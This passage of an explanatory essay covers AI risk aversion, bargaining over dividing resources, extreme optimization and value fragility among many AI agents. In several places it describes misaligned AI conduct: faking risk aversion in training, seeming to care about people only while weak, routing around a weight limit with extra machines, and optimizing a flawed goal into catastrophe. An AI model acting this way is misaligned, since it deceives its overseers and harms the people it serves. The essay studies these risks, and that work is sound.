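Forethought sees no obvious reason why an AI would abandon such odd preferences on reflection, though it might. The preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody can exploit the AI through a series of trades that each look good to it. Facing many similar choices wouldn't lead it to start taking risks either, since an agent with this utility function that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects them as a package.

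It is less clear that training can produce these preferences. Developers can train an AI on gambles over small sums, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* addresses part of this problem by training a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes gambles and then asking it about gambles with astronomically high stakes. According to Forethought, the risk aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly.

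Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four open models to behave as if they always had the description in front of them. They used open-ended situations for training and kept menus of numerical gambles for testing only. In one test question, the model has $70,000 and can choose a gamble with an expected gain of about $14,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything, or one with an expected gain of about $679,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything. The target answer is the first, because it is less likely to lose everything.

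When the question format changed, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models gave the target answer 90% and 95% of the time, while versions trained directly on numerical gambles did so 46% to 57% of the time. On the two Gemma models, direct training worked as well as character training or better, and the larger character-trained Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested its exact degree of risk aversion. The risk aversion carried over only weakly to choices about saving lives or about another person's money. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards.

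These tests use hypothetical wealth, and an AI that already wanted vast resources could fake risk aversion in training. Replying to a reader of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of its writers was unsure whether training could make superintelligent AIs reliably risk-averse in situations very different from their training, but thought the chances were somewhat better for less capable AIs, which could then help with later ones. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers instead find out which of an AI's unintended wants take few resources to satisfy, and satisfy them. This doesn't require changing whether the AI has linear or diminishing returns, but it offers less protection if the AI also has a want that takes many resources to satisfy.

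### Bargaining before or after people are rich

Many people may have satiable wants that matter a lot to them and a linear want that matters much less. For them, the result of a bargain depends on when it happens. Forethought notes that if Nash bargaining happened now, such people might get most of what they want just from goods whose returns diminish quickly. Once they were very rich, their remaining wants would be linear and much harder to satisfy.

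Suppose one party gets 99 units of utility, rising evenly, over the first 1% of resources, and 1 more unit from the other 99%. The second party has linear returns and would get 100 units from all the resources. In an early bargain, neither party owns anything, and both get nothing without a deal. In a late bargain, each already securely owns 1%, and they bargain over the remaining 98%, which neither can use without a deal.

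| Time of the bargain | First party's share | Second party's share | First party's utility | Second party's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1% | 99% | 99 | 99 |
| Late | 50% | 50% | 99.5 | 50 |

In the early bargain, the first party gives up almost everything to protect its most important wants. In the late bargain, those wants are safe and both parties' remaining gains are linear, so they split the rest evenly. If they wait, the second party loses half its utility and the first gains only half a unit. The first party should still prefer to wait unless doing so carries more than about a 0.5% risk of losing everything.

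An early deal therefore raises the two parties' combined utility much more, but it does so by exploiting one side's need. It also has to bind that side later, when that side is rich and would rather have half. Forethought gives another reason to expect different results from early agreements. People don't yet know what they would want after long reflection, so they may be more willing to accept a common process for reflecting now than once they knew where it led them.

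For an AI with the utility function in *Risk-Averse AIs*, the timing would make no difference. If it already has wealth w, gaining x more dollars adds e^(−0.01w)(1 − e^(−0.01x)) to its utility. Its existing wealth changes only the scale of that gain, and the Nash solution does not depend on that scale. It would therefore settle for the same amount whether it was poor or rich, given the same opponent and the same resources to divide.

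## What extreme optimization does inside each territory

An AI that settles for a small share of the resources may still do something very strange with it. Suppose a party controls a share s of a uniform resource and uses all of it for one design, d. If q(d) is the value to that party of having the design everywhere, its utility is

s × q(d).

A party with a thousandth of the universe ranks designs in the same order as it would with the whole universe, because for any share s above zero, s × q(d₁) is greater than s × q(d₂) exactly when q(d₁) is greater than q(d₂). A machine that would fill every galaxy with molecular smiley faces would also fill a single galaxy with them if that were its whole share. The smaller share limits how far the design spreads but doesn't make it less extreme.

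The result doesn't depend on linear returns. The same design is best if utility is the square root of s × q(d), or any other increasing function of s × q(d). An AI with quickly diminishing returns may ask for much less in a bargain, but it will use what it gets in the same way as a linear AI with the same preferences over designs.

Dividing the territory is a problem for the hope that rivals would keep each optimizer away from weird extremes by holding it below 90% of its possible utility. A party that owns a tenth of the territory reaches 10% of its maximum by covering that tenth with its favourite design, even though a mild design used everywhere could also give it 10%.

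A small share can still affect the design in practical ways. Some designs may need a minimum amount of space, as wolves do, though the best design that fits could be just as odd. Searching for better designs also uses resources, and a smaller owner gains less from it. A design that is 0.1% better is worth 10 million extra galaxies to a party with 10 billion, but only 1,000 to a party with a million. Still, a gain of 1,000 galaxies would justify a very long search.

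### Parties that want several things

A party that values several goods with diminishing returns builds a mixture of them. If its utility is √a + √b, where a and b are the fractions of its territory that it gives to two goods, it does best by giving half to each. If it values the second good 10% less, so that its utility is √a + 0.9√b, it still gives that good about 45% of the territory. If its returns are linear, so that its utility is a + 0.9b, the same 10% difference is enough to make it build only the first good.

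In these examples the mixture is the same at every scale, but it changes with scale if returns diminish faster for one good than for the other. Suppose people first meet their basic needs and then use the rest of their resources to make copies of themselves. They devote a larger fraction to basic needs when they have less, so dividing resources among more such people puts a larger fraction into basic needs, though this effect is tiny once each person owns a galaxy.

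A mixture can also consist of several extremes. A party that values only the number of happy minds and artworks will make each one as small as possible, with as few resources as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and a robot maximizes a score that includes only some of them. If the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute that the score omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could take a little more from it and use that to raise its score.

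One example in the paper is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the system maximizes a score that includes only the first two. No attribute can fall below zero, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best outcome for the designers is 5 of each, for a total of 20. The system instead produces about 7.1 of each of the first two and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. With a quarter of this budget, a limit of 25, it produces half as much revenue and engagement, and still no diversity or well-being. In both cases, the designers get 71% of the best possible total.

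The damage can be much worse if the omitted attributes can fall far below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people's losses then have no limit, provided that gains in the other attributes can't keep making up for them. The designers can do better by revising the score at regular intervals as they see what the system neglects. A party could supervise its own territory this way, as long as its AI kept accepting revisions.

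### Satiated parties with resources to spare

A party that wants only a little may not be safer. Alignment researchers often test this idea with a version of the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which someone asks an AI to fill a cauldron that needs only four buckets of water. If the AI's utility rises with the amount of water, it floods the building. If its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to move the water.

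The owner might then give the AI a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. Extra water adds no utility once the cauldron is full, but someone might remove some, or a machine might break. By building more machines to keep refilling the cauldron, the AI can raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. It would use any amount of resources for even this small improvement, because it has no other use for them.

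Another patch is to have the AI accept any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success. This allows both the four-bucket plan and the flood. The AI may still choose the flood if some step of its planning favours it for another reason, such as needing less disk space. It might also build a successor that maximizes, since that could also be an acceptable way to fill the cauldron.

In a division, a satiated party has less reason to go to such lengths, because other parties want the resources. Consider a party that wants a single nature reserve to survive. Each unit of land can hold one reserve, and each reserve has an independent 10% chance of failing, so n reserves give the party a utility of 1 − 0.1ⁿ. If the party owned all 100 units of land, it would build 100 reserves. In a Nash bargain with a linear party, if neither gets anything without a deal, the party gets the n that maximizes

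(1 − 0.1ⁿ) × (100 − n).

The product of the two parties' utilities is 89.1 with one reserve, 97.0 with two and 96.9 with three, so the party that wants reserves gets two units and a 99% chance of success. The bargain makes this party far less extreme than it would have been alone. But the linear party gets the other 98 units and covers them all with its favourite design.

### When a party's AI has the wrong goal

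A party also needs an AI that shares its values. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. People rate the four switch settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The AI gives the first three the same scores but gives the crash a 1, so if it is good enough at getting what it values, it will crash the trains.

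Cross and colleagues prove that, in a world with finitely many states, one such mistake can be enough to cause the worst possible outcome if people consider no state perfect. If they do consider some states perfect, the AI usually has to be wrong about all of those and one more. In a continuous world, any test that allows a little disagreement can be passed by some value function that still leads to the worst outcome. Such a function can agree with people almost everywhere but have a narrow spike at the state they like least. The proofs show that these functions exist, but don't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues expect most of the natural functions that pass a strict test to serve people well.

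The harm also depends on how hard the AI optimizes. In one of their models, all states start out equally likely, and optimization makes the probability of each proportional to e^(k × score), where k is the AI's optimizing power. Suppose a larger railway has 1,000 settings. People rate 499 of them at 0.9, 500 at 0.4 and one, a crash, at 0. The AI's only mistake is to score the crash at 1.

| Optimizing power (k) | Chance of a crash | Average human rating |
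|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.89 |
| 50 | 23% | 0.69 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.02 |

Some optimization helps, because it makes the mediocre settings less likely, but a large amount is disastrous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) finds a similar pattern for AIs with a fixed goal based only on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, a designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information to make such a goal safe for a very capable AI. Random behaviour is safe because it achieves little. An untrained robot would probably fall over, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world. Limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

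Dividing the territory doesn't limit capabilities in this way. If ten parties each ran a tenth of the railway, each party's AI could be just as good at finding the crash in its own tenth. Cross and colleagues suggest designs such as the quantilizer, which chooses at random from, say, the top 10% of its options. On the larger railway, it would choose among the crash and 99 good settings, with a 1% chance of a crash and an average rating of 0.89. But a party that is sure of its AI's values has little reason to accept such a limit.

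Whether strong optimization is harmful also depends on the kind of mistakes the AI makes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats an AI's score for an outcome as the sum of the outcome's true value and an error. If extremely good outcomes are more common than extremely large errors, the highest scores mostly belong to good outcomes, so optimization remains useful. As large errors become relatively more common, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful.

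An AI can also value everything its owner values, but in the wrong proportions. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses when it is harmful to maximize a simplified measure of what one values. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth objected that the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell covers only measures that omit something. Cross and colleagues consider an owner who values 2a + b and an AI that values a + 2b. If a + b can be at most 1, the AI produces only b, and the owner gets half the possible value. If a² + b² can be at most 1, the AI produces some of each, and the owner gets 80%. Such an AI always ends up on the Pareto frontier for the two attributes, but possibly at the point its owner likes least. For example, a restaurant's AI that values both meals served and satisfied customers could serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody.

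If ten parties divide a territory equally and one of their AIs is badly wrong, its owner may lose everything, and the other nine can keep their tenths only if the faulty AI respects the border. If each AI had an independent 30% chance of failing this way, the chance of all ten failing would be about 0.0006%. If all ten used the same AI with the same flaw, the chance would be 30%. In either case, each party has a 30% risk of losing its own share, because the division protects only the other parties from its AI's failure.

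### A share of the world or a chance of all of it

A division's value to anyone with linear returns, whether or not they are a party to it, is the sum of each party's share multiplied by how highly that person rates what the party does with it. A party with a tenth of the resources and an AI that shares its values gets 10% of the possible value from its own territory. If it rates what the other nine parties do with theirs at 0.3 on average, it gets another 27%.

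An outsider has no territory and depends on what others do with theirs. If ten parties have equal shares, and the outsider rates nine of their designs at 0 and one at 0.3, the division is worth 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 to the outsider. Giving everything to one of the ten at random is worth the same, since the outsider would have a 10% chance of 0.3. An insider with linear returns is also indifferent between a tenth of the world and a 10% chance of all of it.

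For people with diminishing returns, a share is better. "What if there are lots of different AIs?", a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses a related suggestion that people who could make one AI in ten good might secure a tenth of the universe by making a great many AIs. The table assumes that the AIs divide the universe equally and that each has an independent 10% chance of being good.

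| Number of AIs | Chance that at least one is good | Expected share held by good AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 10% |

Someone who wants as many good galaxies as possible gains nothing in expectation from having more AIs. But someone satisfied with 1% of the universe would go from a 10% chance to near certainty of getting it. That improvement depends on the AIs failing independently, but developers who train a hundred AIs by the same method might get a hundred with the same fault. An AI must also be good, not just seem to care about people while it is young and weak.

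Adding parties also raises the chance that one of them is dangerous to all the others. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers "destroyers", who would ruin everything if they could, for example by racing through space as fast as possible or setting off a physical process that destroys the universe. If one person in a million is a destroyer, a group of 10,000 powerholders has about a 1% chance of including one, and a group of a million has a 63% chance. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one actor could do so much damage. If one could, adding people beyond about 10,000 would reduce the expected value of the future in its model.

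### Carlsmith's question about many optimizers

How well an outsider fares depends on how good a party's ideal world is by the outsider's values. Carlsmith uses the term "value fragility" for the claim that if two agents have slightly different values, each should expect very little value from a world the other has intensely optimized. Yudkowsky's examples include a future without boredom, in which people relive a single perfect experience forever, and one without consciousness, in which nobody experiences anything.

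Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* gives the main argument for the claim. Two sets of values may agree about ordinary choices but disagree about some of the far larger range of possibilities that a powerful optimizer considers. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then head to opposite ends of the region. A classical utilitarian and a negative utilitarian both want to relieve suffering today, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarian might empty it.

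The argument applies to people as well as AIs. Forethought points out that even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best, or which kinds of brain produce the most well-being per unit of resources. Carlsmith imagines them filling the universe with slightly different kinds of perfect pleasure, with each seeing almost no value in the other's kind. If such small differences matter this much, people might conclude that they can't trust anyone else with the future, perhaps including their future selves.

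Carlsmith doesn't endorse this conclusion, and wouldn't be surprised if many other people's ideal futures turned out to be very good. The claim also has clear exceptions. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering may be content with a universe of paperclips or rocks. An agent might also care a little about what others want. Suppose an AI with linear returns owns everything, and would value fully satisfying an outsider as much as owning 2% of the universe. If 1% is enough to do that, the AI will hand it over. If the outsider also has linear returns, 1% would satisfy only a hundredth of what the outsider wants, so the AI would keep everything.

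Carlsmith then asks whether value fragility also applies when many agents shape the future and none of them has exactly your values. Multipolar value fragility is the claim that it does, and Carlsmith describes two ways it could be true. In the first, the agents gain so much from cooperating that they act as a single agent with a merged utility function, which optimizes as intensely as any other agent. Yudkowsky has argued that a group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably do this. In the second, the agents divide the universe and each optimizes its own part.

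Carlsmith isn't sure that agents would really merge or divide the universe. They might not merge even if they could gain by it, and a balance of power may not usually lead to a division. But if they did either, the outsider would fare badly. A merged agent that maximizes a weighted sum still looks for the highest score, and the formula for a division shows that making a territory smaller doesn't make the designs in it less extreme.

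One hopeful reply is that having more agents makes it more likely that one of them shares your values. Carlsmith notes that this would make you an insider, so it doesn't help someone whose values nobody holds. Matthew Barnett, a reader of Carlsmith's essay, points out that although a selfish individual is vastly weaker than the rest of humanity, laws and moral norms usually let that person live in peace with a small part of the world's wealth. He hopes that powerful AIs would treat humans similarly. That would protect people with modest wants very well, but it would do so by giving them a territory, which an outsider lacks.

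Another reply is that agents who live together "rub up against each other" rather than retreating to their own territories, and something healthier may come of it. Carlsmith finds this worth exploring but asks why the result would be better by an outsider's standards. In a comment on the essay, Cotton-Barratt suggests that when many agents depend on one another, each has reason to reward considerate behaviour in the others, so considerate values tend to spread. A variety of viewpoints also makes it less likely that everyone overlooks something important. Cotton-Barratt concludes that value may be only somewhat fragile, so several attempts at getting it right would help a lot.

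Later work develops parts of this reply. *The value of moral diversity* suggests that powerful people may reflect better if equals argue with them than if they hear only from flatterers and obedient AIs. Someone with rare values might also develop an insight that the others would accept once they understood it. Forethought thinks that moving from one powerholder to tens or hundreds would bring most of the benefit of argument, and that 10,000 would probably be enough to include people who search every known value system for such insights. These benefits depend on the powerholders talking to each other before their values are fixed, and they could easily stay in their own territories instead.

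Competition might also favour some familiar values. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), contrasts "AI monotheism", where one AI comes to dominate, with "AI polytheism", where many compete, and asks how human values might survive among the many. Drives that help agents cooperate could be useful to almost any group that has to live together. However, there may be many ways to build a cooperative agent, and some could produce drives very unlike human kindness. Agents who can safely ignore each other once they have divided the galaxies would also have less use for cooperative drives.

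These replies give an outsider some reason to prefer many agents to one, but most of the benefit would have to come either before the division or through continued contact afterward. None of them shows that an agent left alone with a smaller territory would optimize it less intensely.

### Whether a blend protects outsiders

A blend has to satisfy more than one party, which rules out some designs that a single party would choose. Whether this helps an outsider depends on what the parties require. Suppose one party cares equally about bliss and freedom, another cares equally about wisdom and freedom, and neither cares about beauty. Each galaxy has a level of each feature, and the squares of the levels can add up to at most 1. On its own territory, each party chooses 0.71 of each feature it values. The best blend for two equal parties has 0.82 of freedom and 0.41 each of bliss and wisdom. It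 gives each party a utility of 0.87, compared with 0.75 under an even division if each party also cares about what happens on the other's territory. The table gives the average level of the one feature that each outsider cares about.

| Feature the outsider values | Two territories | One blend |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom, which both parties want | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Bliss, which one party wants | 0.35 | 0.41 |
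| Beauty, which neither party wants | 0 | 0 |

The outsider who values freedom does best because the blend gives most weight to what the parties have in common. The outsider who values beauty gets nothing from either deal. If beauty used up resources, a hundred parties who ignored it would leave it out as surely as one would.

A blend can help an outsider much more if a good world needs many ingredients and each party overlooks different ones. Suppose an outsider thinks a world is worthless unless it has ten particular ingredients, and each of three parties has an independent 70% chance of caring about any given one. A single party has a 2.8% chance of caring about all ten. If the three divide the world, the chance that at least one territory has every ingredient is about 8%. If they agree on a blend that includes everything any of them cares about, the chance that it has all ten is about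 76%. The blend may still have the ingredients in the wrong proportions, and if all three parties overlook the same ingredients, it does no better than one party alone.

Whatever the parties want, they will likely produce some things that outsiders value. Forethought notes that people with almost any goal will probably acquire knowledge, spread life and complex systems, and achieve feats of engineering, some of which may be valuable for their own sake. But people usually produce less of something if they want it only as a means. A person who uses books to become well-read will probably own fewer of them than a collector. Such goods also give an outsider little reason to prefer a blend, because the parties would need them in separate territories too. Pooling resources for a single shared good doesn't help an outsider much either, because the result has to meet only one standard.

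A blend can even be worse for an outsider than a division. Suppose a third person has no say in how the region is used and cares only about wolves, which need large connected ranges. If the wilderness party gets the northern half, the wolves can live there. If both parties instead prefer small towns in continuous forest, the wolves may have nowhere to live, even though the blend is a moderate compromise between the two parties.
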